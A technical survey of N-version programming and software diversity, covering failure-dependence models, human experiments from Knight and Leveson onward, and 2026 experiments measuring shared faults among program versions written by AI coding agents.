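In practice a manager rarely knows the difficulty functions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers may know which mistakes a method tends to prevent, but not which inputs the remaining faults will affect or how often those inputs will occur. Using two design notations helps only if it changes the programmers' mistakes, and through them the faults and then the failures, and the benefit can disappear at any step. Littlewood and Strigini advise adopting every measure that looks useful, costs little and has no evident drawback, and choosing among the expensive ones by considering where common failures are most likely to come from.

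Forced diversity can also help when it does not make the versions fail on different inputs. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) examines the chance that a project delivers a system less reliable than required. A pair that fails only when both versions fail cannot be less reliable than its better member. The pair can therefore miss the reliability target only if both versions miss it.

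Suppose that a version misses the target with probability 0.05 under method A and 0.5 under method B, and that nobody knows in advance which method is better. Requiring one version of each gives a worst-case risk of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If each team instead tosses a coin to choose its method, a version misses the target with probability 0.275, and the worst-case risk is 0.275², or about 0.076. Free choice would give a lower risk than forced choice only if the teams chose the better method more than 76 per cent of the time. Forcing the choice therefore protects against a bad method, whether or not it also makes the versions fail in different cases. A manager who already knew that A was much better would face a harder decision, because two A versions would have a worst-case risk of only 0.0025.

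### Developments that are not isolated

So far, the two developments have had no influence on each other and no chance events in common. Real teams receive the same corrections to the specification, face the same change of deadline and often run the same tests. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to such projects. They treat anything that affects both developments, and could have turned out otherwise, as a random influence. Once its outcome is fixed, the versions again fail independently on any given input. Averaging over the possible outcomes adds a third term:

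probability of joint failure = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance due to shared influences.

One of their examples is the choice of compiler, and invented numbers show its effect. Suppose that a version has a 2 per cent chance of failing on a certain hard input if the project builds it with compiler X and no chance if it uses compiler Y, and that the project chooses the compiler by tossing a coin.

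| How the project decides | Both versions fail on this input |
|---|---|
| One toss picks the compiler for both versions | ½ × 0.02² = 0.0002 |
| A separate toss for each version | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| One toss decides which version gets X, and the other gets Y | 0.02 × 0 = 0 |

Under all three arrangements, each version has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The versions are twice as likely to fail together when they share the choice as when the choices are made separately, and they never fail together when the choices are deliberately opposite.

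Salako and Strigini proved that the improvement from the first row to the second is general. If two versions come from the same development process, replacing a shared random influence with a separate draw for each version never makes joint failure more likely on average, provided nothing else changes. If the processes differ, the same holds when the influence tends to help or hinder both versions together, as a longer deadline would. If it helps one version on the inputs where it hinders the other, as in the last row, keeping it shared is better. They also showed that Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing two equally good methods still holds when the developments share influences.

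The proviso that nothing else changes is easy to break. A project that cancels a shared round of testing removes a shared influence, but both versions keep faults that the tests would have found, and the system may well be worse. Popov and Littlewood examined this trade-off in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, correcting the specification removes a likely cause of faults in every version but may pass one team's view of the problem on to the others. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when teams should communicate, and strict isolation isn't always best. Their work does confirm Eckhardt and Lee's warning for versions that come from the same process. Shared influences can only add to the joint failures of such versions, so perfect isolation was the most favourable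 case.

### Variants compiled from one source program

Variants share far more than versions do. A calculation illustrates how this affects a vote, using values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured ones.

Let *s* be the probability that all variants fail on an input in the same way, for instance because the source program contains a wrong formula. Let *c* be the probability that one variant fails for a reason peculiar to it, such as a miscompilation or a fault in its processor, and assume that these peculiar failures are independent. A single variant then fails with probability of about *s* + *c*. A vote of three fails if the shared failure occurs or if at least two variants have peculiar failures, with probability of about

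*s* + 3*c*².

This is Eckhardt and Lee's model again, with a difficulty of 1 on a fraction *s* of the inputs and *c* on the rest.

| | *s* | *c* | One variant fails | Vote of three fails | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared failures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.000003 × 10⁻⁴ | Removes about 9% of failures |
| Mostly peculiar failures | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.003 × 10⁻⁵ | About 11 times fewer failures |

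A single variant is equally reliable in both rows, so a designer could not tell which row applies by testing one variant. In both rows, voting removes almost all of the peculiar failures but none of the shared ones, so the improvement cannot exceed (*s* + *c*)/*s*, however many variants the system runs.

Safety engineers split the failure rates of redundant hardware in the same way. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), for example, divides each channel's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part, where β is the fraction due to common causes. The first row corresponds to a β of about 0.91 and the second to about 0.09.

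The assumption that peculiar failures are independent matters less than the size of *s*. If the peculiar failures in the second row are concentrated, as in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.01 on 1 per cent of inputs, 3*c*² rises a hundredfold, from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The vote still fails only about one-eighth as often as a single variant. In the first row, a similar concentration would make no visible difference.

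The calculation leaves out shared faults that give each variant a different wrong output, such as reading an unset variable. A voter can detect these failures, so they are much less dangerous than those counted in *s* for a system that can stop safely.

Littlewood and Strigini call using different compilers very cheap and therefore desirable, although "presumably ineffective" against faults in the application program. This amounts to judging that different compilers reduce *c* but not *s*. If so, their value for a given system depends on how many of its failures come from the source program and how many from the compiler and the hardware.

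### What measurements have to settle

The models show that versions would fail independently only by coincidence, but they don't show how far real versions are from independence. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions failed together more often than independent versions would. So did the AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

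Such a result is hard to carry over to another project. In the running example, a pair was a hundred times worse than independence would predict and a hundred times better than one version. Suppose better programmers make each version ten times more reliable. If they do it by lowering the difficulty of the hard inputs from 0.01 to 0.001, the pair is still a hundred times worse than independence would predict but is now a thousand times better than one version. If they instead make nine-tenths of the hard inputs easy and leave the rest unchanged, the pair is a thousand times worse than independence would predict and still a hundred times better than one version. Popov and colleagues object to extrapolating from experiments for the same reason, because no theory establishes which of the two ratios, if either, should stay the same.

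Experiments on separately written versions need to establish how unevenly failures are spread over the inputs, and whether changing the language, method or programmer changes which inputs are hard. The covariance can be positive or negative. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive value from the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

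For compiled variants, the ratio of *s* to *c* matters most, and it will differ between compiler faults, source-code faults and hardware faults. The assumption that peculiar failures are independent also needs checking, because two compilers may mishandle the same unusual source code, just as two programmers may mishandle the same hard input. All of these models also assume that inputs are drawn at random according to how often they occur in normal use. An attacker can instead search for an input that defeats every variant at once, and use it to cause an otherwise rare joint failure at will.

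## Experiments with versions written by people

To measure how often separately written versions fail together, researchers have to commission many programs to the same specification and run them on the same inputs. This is expensive, so most experiments have used students and small programs. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran the best-known experiment in the mid-1980s.

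### The Launch Interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson asked for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives a radar track of 2 to 100 points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It tests the track against 15 conditions, such as whether any two consecutive points lie more than a given distance apart. It then combines the conditions in pairs, using rules supplied with the input, into a 15-by-15 table of true-or-false values. It derives 15 more values from the table and orders a launch only if all of them are true. Each version had to output the table, the 15 values and the launch decision, 241 results in all.

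Twenty-seven students in advanced courses, 9 at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. The versions were between 310 and 781 lines long. The specification was only six pages long because it contained nothing about algorithms, which left the programmers as free as possible to differ.

The students tested their own programs, which then each had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this test only checked that a program was fit to take part. Each version received a different set of inputs, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the versions on one million random inputs, drawn from a distribution that people at Boeing considered realistic.

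Six of the 27 versions never failed. On average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9 per cent.

To test for independence, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of version *i*. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on an input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of 27 similar products, each with one factor (1 − *p*ᵢ) replaced by *p*ᵢ. The probability that two or more versions fail is then *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code calculates that this should have happened about 127 times over a million inputs, but it happened 1,255 times.

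The test statistic expresses the difference in standard deviations. With *n* inputs and *K* observed coincident failures, it is

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

which comes to about 100 here. If the versions were independent, *z* would exceed 2.33 only once in a hundred such experiments. The formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small probabilities, but Shape of Code points out that this cannot matter when the difference is so large.

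Voting still greatly reduced failures. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) found that a majority vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over every possible group of three versions, compared with 698 for a single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, a majority vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

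### Why different mistakes failed on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to faults in the code. In some cases, several programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In an example from Knight and Leveson's 1986 journal article, programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so rounding can make different angles look the same.

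Other coincident failures came from mistakes that had nothing obvious in common and were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found the explanation by examining what each program was computing for the inputs that caused these failures. Some inputs are special cases that cause trouble at several points in a solution. Two programmers may overlook such a case in different steps, and both programs then fail on that input. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to how the programs were developed would do little to prevent this.

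Knight (1987), *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes work in which Paul Ammann and Knight mapped some of the inputs that caused failures. They took a failing radar track and varied two of its coordinates in small steps, holding the rest fixed. The failing inputs formed solid regions, with no correct answers inside them at the resolution they used. The regions varied greatly in size. One could be mapped in steps of 0.2 on a scale from −40 to 40, while another needed steps of a millionth. A tester could easily come close to the second region many times without hitting it.

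Ammann and Knight used these maps to study a form of diversity that needs only one program, which the system runs again on slightly altered data. Moving each radar point by 0.01, less than the assumed error of the radar, often took the input out of a small failure region and produced a correct answer. This worked much less well for a fault with a large region.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not really tested N-version programming. They used the term to mean the full UCLA process, and Knight and Leveson had set a class assignment. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

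Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published descriptions of the method and had isolated the programmers in the same way as the UCLA group had. Some of the students were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities, so it is very unlikely that conversations between programmers caused the result.

The critics also called the testing inadequate and the programs poor. But the students had tested their programs before the 200-input acceptance test, and the programs' failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. Kelly's 18 programs from an earlier experiment failed on 27 per cent of inputs, although Knight and Leveson concede that those 100 inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

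Avizienis and Lyu considered Knight and Leveson's task too small to leave room for diversity. Their own flight control experiment at UCLA had a 64-page specification and programs of more than 1,200 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. According to the UCLA report itself, these requirements limited the differences between versions. The reply is convincing on this point and supports the concern that fixed comparison points make versions more alike.

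The UCLA group offered its own results as counter-evidence. Six teams had written the flight control program in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that a voter compares outputs, and different faults can make the outputs of several versions wrong at the same time. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for these programs, so nobody could say whether the programs failed independently.

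Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that only similar wrong answers can make the system output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. They are right about systems that have no safe way to stop, but their count is too pessimistic for systems that can stop safely.

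All of these experiments used students. Professionals might do better, but one participant with more than ten years of scientific programming experience made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for this one program, said that the result might not extend to others, and advised against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems if the reliability analysis assumed independence. None of the criticisms undermines these conclusions. It took other experiments to find out whether a better process would produce fewer common faults.

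### Reactor protection, and failures that hide each other

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), a collaboration between organisations in England, Norway and Finland, teams of experienced programmers in each country wrote programs for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. Bishop, Esp and colleagues write in *PODS* that the project aimed to measure how different development techniques affect reliability. Between them, the teams used two specifications and two programming languages.

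The project ran the three programs on the same inputs and investigated every disagreement, a method called back-to-back testing. According to Bishop, all the faults found this way came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams had often filled the gaps differently, so five of the faults each affected only one version, and only two affected two versions. Separate teams can therefore give some protection against a vague specification, because they may misread it in different ways.

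An earlier experiment at the German nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, with three versions in three languages, shows why specification faults tend to dominate in finished programs. Acceptance testing removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the faults that came from the specification. These were only 12 of the 104 faults at first, but 10 of the 18 that remained after testing.

A follow-up to PODS modified early versions of the programs so that researchers could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults in different programs, they divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently. The ratio was far above 1 for some pairs and far below 1 for others. In the pairs with very low ratios, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two never caused a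 wrong output on the same input.

Many of the high ratios came from known faults in the requirements, but some belonged to pairs that had neither input data nor errors in common. Bishop attributes these to error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, the output is still correct whenever another condition is true, so the error is visible only when all the other conditions are false.

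Let *P*₀ be the probability that the others are false, and let the two programs make internal errors independently with probabilities *a* and *b*. The first program's output is wrong with probability *aP*₀ and the second's with probability *bP*₀. Both programs receive the same input, so the masking disappears for both at once, and they fail together with probability *abP*₀. The ratio is therefore

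*abP*₀ / (*aP*₀ × *bP*₀) = 1/*P*₀.

If the other conditions are all false on 5 per cent of inputs, the programs fail together 20 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their internal errors are independent.

The Launch Interceptor program contains many such "or" operations. Bishop estimates that masking could raise its coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, which makes the program something of a worst case. Masking alone could produce the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson measured, but it probably explains only part of it, because Brilliant and colleagues found programmers making equivalent errors. Masking also makes the tenfold excess a poor guide to programs that mostly do arithmetic.

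### Two experiments with the same navigation program

In 1985 NASA sponsored an experiment at four American universities, where 20 pairs of graduate students each wrote a program that calculates a vehicle's acceleration. The program reads eight accelerometers, decides which of them have failed, and uses the rest. The task is mainly arithmetic with little masking, and the versions still failed together. NASA's David Eckhardt led the analysis. His group included Kelly, one of the critics, and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

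The specification caused some of the problems. The teams sent in an average of about 150 questions each, and the coordinators struggled to keep up. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system tests found 61 distinct faults in the 20 programs. Seven were similar faults that occurred in several programs, in one case in 14. Most of these were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

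The experiment also produced coincident failures from different faults. Two versions had unrelated mistakes in the module that identifies failed sensors. Each mistake made its program use too many or too few sensors around the time a sensor failed, so a single sensor failure could start a burst of wrong outputs from both versions.

Reported gains from voting vary widely. Bishop reports that three versions voting together failed a quarter as often as a single version. Littlewood and colleagues give separate figures for six operating states, defined by how many sensors had already failed and whether another was failing. The improvement ranges from 2 to 64 times across these states. Bishop's figure is close to theirs for normal operation, with all sensors working. Any overall average depends on how often sensors are assumed to fail.

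In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program in C, from a corrected specification. They had 12 weeks, and each program had to pass about 1,200 test cases to be accepted. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, then ran the 34 versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times, and in 57 cases two of them failed together.

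From this, Cai and colleagues estimate that a vote of three makes failures about 15,000 times rarer, but they mistakenly divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each failing pair belonged to only one group. Each pair belongs to 32 groups, because any of the other 32 versions can be the third member. Correcting this reduces the improvement to about 450 times. Their statistical model gives a range of 900 to 20,000 times, but that range relies on the same mistaken count. For the NASA programs, they give an improvement of 80 to 330 times without showing how they calculated it. This is far more than Bishop or Littlewood and colleagues report.

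A comparison that Cai and colleagues did not make is more revealing. The failure counts of the four faulty versions imply about 63 coincident failures under independence, very close to the 57 observed. But the individual pairs were not independent:

| Pair of versions | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |

Versions 22 and 34 both contained mistakes in detecting failed sensors, and they failed together three times as often as expected by chance. Versions 22 and 29 failed under different conditions and never failed together. These differences nearly cancel, so the total number of joint failures is close to what independence would produce, even though two of the three pairs were far from independent. A project that had picked one pair at random would have learned little about the others.

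Both pairs that failed together included version 34, a badly organised program in which the students had hard-coded the answers to particular test cases. Without it, no two versions would have failed together. Cai and colleagues kept it in the analysis, which was the cautious choice.

### Does a stricter process help?

Lyu and He (1993) tested the critics' conjecture in *Improving the N-Version Programming Process Through the Evolution of a Design Paradigm*. Working with the avionics company Rockwell, they had teams write an automatic landing program under strict rules for communication and for comparing intermediate results. Bishop reports that the teams asked only 11 questions each, and that no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Two similar faults appeared among 12 versions, and neither affected more than two versions.

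After a first acceptance test, seven of the 12 versions had no known faults, and a system that took a vote of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version. When the system also corrected wrong values inside the versions, the improvement rose to about 58 times. After a second test, 11 of the 12 versions were free of faults.

These results support the view that process matters, but they do not separate the causes. The acceptance tests were far more extensive than Knight and Leveson's, and testing alone cut the remaining faults from about 0.5 to 0.05 per thousand lines of code between the first test and the second. The required comparison points may also have made the programs more alike, a complaint Knight and Leveson had made about the UCLA versions.

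The programming language seems to matter less. Across several experiments, Bishop found fewer faults in strictly checked languages such as Ada and Modula-2 than in assembly language, but little connection between the language and the number of common faults. This makes sense if most common faults come from misreading the problem.

| Experiment | Versions | Programmers | Improvement from a vote of three |
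|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, launch decision | 27 | Individual students | 19 times |
| PODS, reactor protection | 3 | Experienced teams | Not comparable: only one group of three |
| NASA, acceleration | 20 | Pairs of graduate students | 2 to 64 times, depending on the sensors |
| Lyu and He, automatic landing | 12 | Teams under strict rules | 13 times, or 58 with error correction |
| Cai and colleagues, acceleration | 34 | Teams of four undergraduates | About 450 times, after correction |

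### Voting compared with checks inside the program

A project can also look for errors by adding checks to a single program. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) compared this approach with voting in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. They asked 24 programmers to write checks for the Launch Interceptor program, first from the specification alone and then with access to an existing version's code.

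The programmers differed greatly in skill. Some put useful checks in the wrong place, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone did less well than both kinds together. Even so, the checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. A check can examine intermediate values, so it can detect an error that is masked in the final results, which are all that a voter compares.

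Comparing outputs takes less work, because nobody has to work out the right answer. Bishop reports that comparison found 18 of 27 faults in this study, as many as the more laborious methods. In another experiment, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson used eight versions of a different program. Comparison found 123 of 270 faults there and again did as well as any alternative.

Back-to-back testing did much better when researchers repeated it on the PODS programs, finding 31 of 33 faults. Part of the reason was the rule for counting a detection. In the two American studies, a fault counted as detected only if the majority was right, so it went undetected when two wrong programs outvoted a correct one. The PODS researchers investigated all three programs after any disagreement, then corrected the faults and tested again, which uncovered further faults that the first ones had hidden. People have time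 to find out which program is right during development, whereas a voter in a running system has to accept the majority's output.

Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures, which are the faults that matter most when versions vote on a result. Knight and Leveson suggest that if several programmers overlook a special case, the people writing the tests are likely to overlook it too.

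### Several versions or one good one

Three versions cost roughly three times as much as one, and a project could instead spend that money on making a single version as good as possible. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that three ordinary versions are the better use of the money.

Hatton compared the gain in reliability from voting among three ordinary versions with the gain from writing a single version using state-of-the-art methods. In the Knight and Leveson data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 compared with one ordinary version. If the best available methods reduced a single program's failures only fivefold, the three ordinary versions would fail almost four times less often than the one good version. Hatton judged that the comparison favoured diversity, and that diversity's advantage would grow at higher levels of reliability.

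That last step assumes that the gain from voting increases as the versions improve, even if it increases more slowly than it would if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the Knight and Leveson data by removing the worst versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process.

| Worst versions removed | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, vote of three | Gain |
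|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 31.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 122 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 |

The gain eventually grows, as Hatton expected. But it first falls from 19 to 7, because removing the four worst versions reduced the failures of single versions much more than those of the vote. The large gains near the bottom of the table are based on few failures, since half of the 12 versions left in the last row never failed.

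The NASA data show the opposite trend. In the three states where no sensor was failing, a single version failed on fewer than 100 inputs in a million, and voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2 to 5. In the two states where single versions failed most often, the factors were 64 and 12. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed for this purpose. The NASA figures describe the same programs under easier and harder conditions, and the Knight and Leveson figures come from discarding programs after seeing how they performed, neither of which is the same as a company improving its methods. Still, the opposite trends are enough to show that the gain need not grow as versions become more reliable, and preliminary modelling by Littlewood and colleagues also allowed either trend.

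The Hong Kong experiment shows that the failure rate of individual versions is only loosely connected to the improvement from voting. Its average version failed twice as often as the average version in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but voting brought an improvement of about 450 times, compared with 19 times in theirs.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla (2008) studied a much larger collection of programs, with thousands of entries written to the same specifications for an online programming contest run by the University of Valladolid. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently, but as the programs became more reliable, their joint failures increasingly exceeded what independence predicts. This fits Hatton's assumption that the gain grows more slowly than under independence, but it does not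 guarantee that the gain keeps growing. The contest problems were also short puzzles, very different from flight control.

The pessimistic calculation that Bishop used to compare pairs with triples also applies to this choice. If each version has a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults, a single program and a vote of three carry the same risk. At 90 per cent the vote carries about a third of the risk, and at 99 per cent about a thirtieth. On these figures, diversity reduces risk by a larger factor when the programs are already good. But the calculation assumes that versions contain faults independently of each other, which would be false if the specification were ambiguous. It also ignores the money saved by writing only one program, which could go into further testing.

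Hardly anyone has measured what that money would buy. Knight and Leveson noted that only one university experiment, Shimeall and Leveson's, had compared N-version programming with the alternatives. Knight and Leveson themselves preferred other methods, and they objected above all to claims of extreme reliability based on the use of several versions. In American civil aviation, a critical system may fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a million test inputs cannot show whether any set of versions meets that limit.

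Neither three ordinary versions nor one excellent version helps if the requirement is wrong. Bishop therefore suggests that the money may be better spent on a second protection system that works on a different principle.

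## Experiments with versions written by AI models

The main expense of N-version programming was paying several teams to write the same program, and AI models have removed most of that expense. A large language model can write a short program from a specification within minutes, so a project can now afford dozens of versions. But the models have learned from much of the same published code. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, warned that they may share weaknesses, just as people taught in much the same way overlook the same things. In 2026, several research groups measured the overlap.

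### The Launch Interceptor experiment with coding agents

In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus published *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it create files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. The researchers had 23 models in five harnesses each write the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Every agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers.

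Twelve of the 69 attempts produced no usable program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case acceptance test. The other 48 versions ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs. The average version failed on 387 inputs in a million, and the average student program on 698. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower failure rates than the student programs, so this difference does not show that agents program better than people.

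Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 29 standard deviations above the roughly 115 that independence predicts. One very bad version makes this 3.7-fold excess look milder than the students' tenfold excess. That version failed on 10,469 inputs, so by chance alone it would often have failed together with another. Without it, independence would predict only about 31 coincident failures, and the observed number would still be 429.

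Among the Rust versions alone, 419 inputs caused coincident failures, against an expected 5. The Pascal versions and the Python versions each had 419 such inputs as well.

### The circle through three points

Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three.

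The smallest circle around three points is the same as the circle through them unless the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. For example, the smallest circle around (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) has the long side as its diameter, so its radius is 4, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 4.5, the points fit, but a faulty program that uses the circle through all three will report that they don't.

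Ron and colleagues trace most of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This part was hard but not ambiguous, and it resembles the special cases that the students got wrong, since a model that overlooks obtuse triangles can get everything else right. The acceptance test offered little protection, because a version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

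Two conditions about angles were ambiguous. Both depend on whether the angle formed by three points differs from a straight line (an angle of π) by more than an amount ε. A program can check whether the inside angle is below π − ε or whether the outside angle is above π + ε. The checks are mathematically equivalent, but the supplied comparison function treats two numbers as equal when they differ by less than a small fraction of their size, so it is more lenient with larger numbers. If that fraction is one in a million and ε is 1, an inside angle 3 millionths below its threshold of 2.14 counts as smaller, while the matching outside angle, 3 millionths above its threshold of 4.14, counts as equal. The reference program used the inside angle, so versions that used the outside one failed on such inputs. This is another case of the consistent comparison problem, and it is debatable whether those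 versions were wrong.

Versions written in different languages or by different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Among all pairs in which both versions had failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found this in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

### How much voting helped

The 48 versions can be combined into 17,296 sets of three. On average, a majority vote within a set failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single version, and 11,844 of the sets never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

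The averages overstate the benefit of N-version programming because one version caused most of the failures. The 48 versions failed about 18,600 times in total, and the worst one accounted for 10,469 of those failures, which any two sound versions would outvote.

The published counts of identical pairs and failure-free sets exactly fit a pattern in which eighteen versions, including the worst one, fail on the same 419 inputs. In this pattern, two others, probably those with the angle problem, both fail on 10 other inputs, and each remaining failure occurs in only one version. The averages can therefore be split by cause.

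| Cause | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The fault shared by 18 versions | 157 | 131 |
| Faults whose failures no other version shares | 230 | 0 |
| The 10 inputs shared by two versions | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Voting removed every failure that was unique to one version, but only a sixth of those from the shared fault. Without the worst version, the average falls from 173 failures per million inputs for a single version to 123 for a vote of three, a reduction of 29 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when all versions are included. A vote of five would do little better. On the 419 difficult inputs, 18 of the 48 versions are wrong, so a group of five would still often include at least three wrong versions, and the average vote would fail on about 111 inputs per million.

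The number of failure-free sets needs a similar correction. Of these 11,844 sets, 10,296 had at least two members that never failed, so the vote could not fail either. Of the 7,000 sets with fewer than two such members, only 1,548 had no failures, and these benefited from their members failing on different inputs. The worst sets failed 419 times, as often as a single version with the circle fault.

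Voting still has a modest benefit. Picking one version at random gave a 56 per cent chance of getting one that never failed, while picking three gave a 68 per cent chance of getting a vote that never failed. Voting also guards against picking a terrible version. However, all 11 accepted versions from one agent, OpenAI Codex, were free of failures, so any one of them would have beaten the average vote, though nobody could have known that before running the million tests.

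### Twelve models and 224 problems

One program with one dominant fault is weak evidence of how often models share faults in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models solved each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with five attempts for each of three prompts. The researchers asked simply for a program in one prompt, for step-by-step reasoning in another, and for an unconventional solution in the third. They discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

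Their statistic compares two programs at a time. If one fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, then under independence they should share *E* = *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. With *O* observed shared failures, the statistic is

*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √( *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)) ).

Suppose two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, *Z* is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. The calculation starts from each program's own number of failures, so two programs do not look dependent merely because both fail often.

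The average *Z* on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. An average of 2.04 indicates strong overlap, since two programs with identical failures on ten tests always score 3.

The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases. An edge case tends to expose one particular weakness. For example, programs that use a slow algorithm or store a number in too small a format will all fail on the largest permitted input, even if they differ in every other way. Failures on edge cases probably do overlap more, but the raw scores exaggerate the increase because the highest possible score, √(*T* − 1), rises with the number of tests, *T*. It is 3 for the 10 ordinary tests and about 4.5 for the 21 edge cases. Divided by these limits, the averages are roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.76 for edge cases, provided that all ten ordinary tests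 entered the calculation.

### Redundancy effectiveness

Nogueira and colleagues also asked how much of the benefit that independence would bring a majority vote actually delivers. They count a program as correct only if it passes every test. For each set of programs, let *A* be the fraction of its members that are correct, and let *V* be 1 if the majority vote passes every test and 0 if it does not. Let *I* be the probability that the vote would pass every test if the programs failed independently at their observed rates. If *m* is the probability that a majority passes one test under that assumption, then *I* = *m*ᵀ. Adding over many sets,

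redundancy effectiveness = Σ(*V* − *A*) / Σ(*I* − *A*).

A value of 1 means that voting gained as much as it would from independent programs, and 0 means that it gained nothing.

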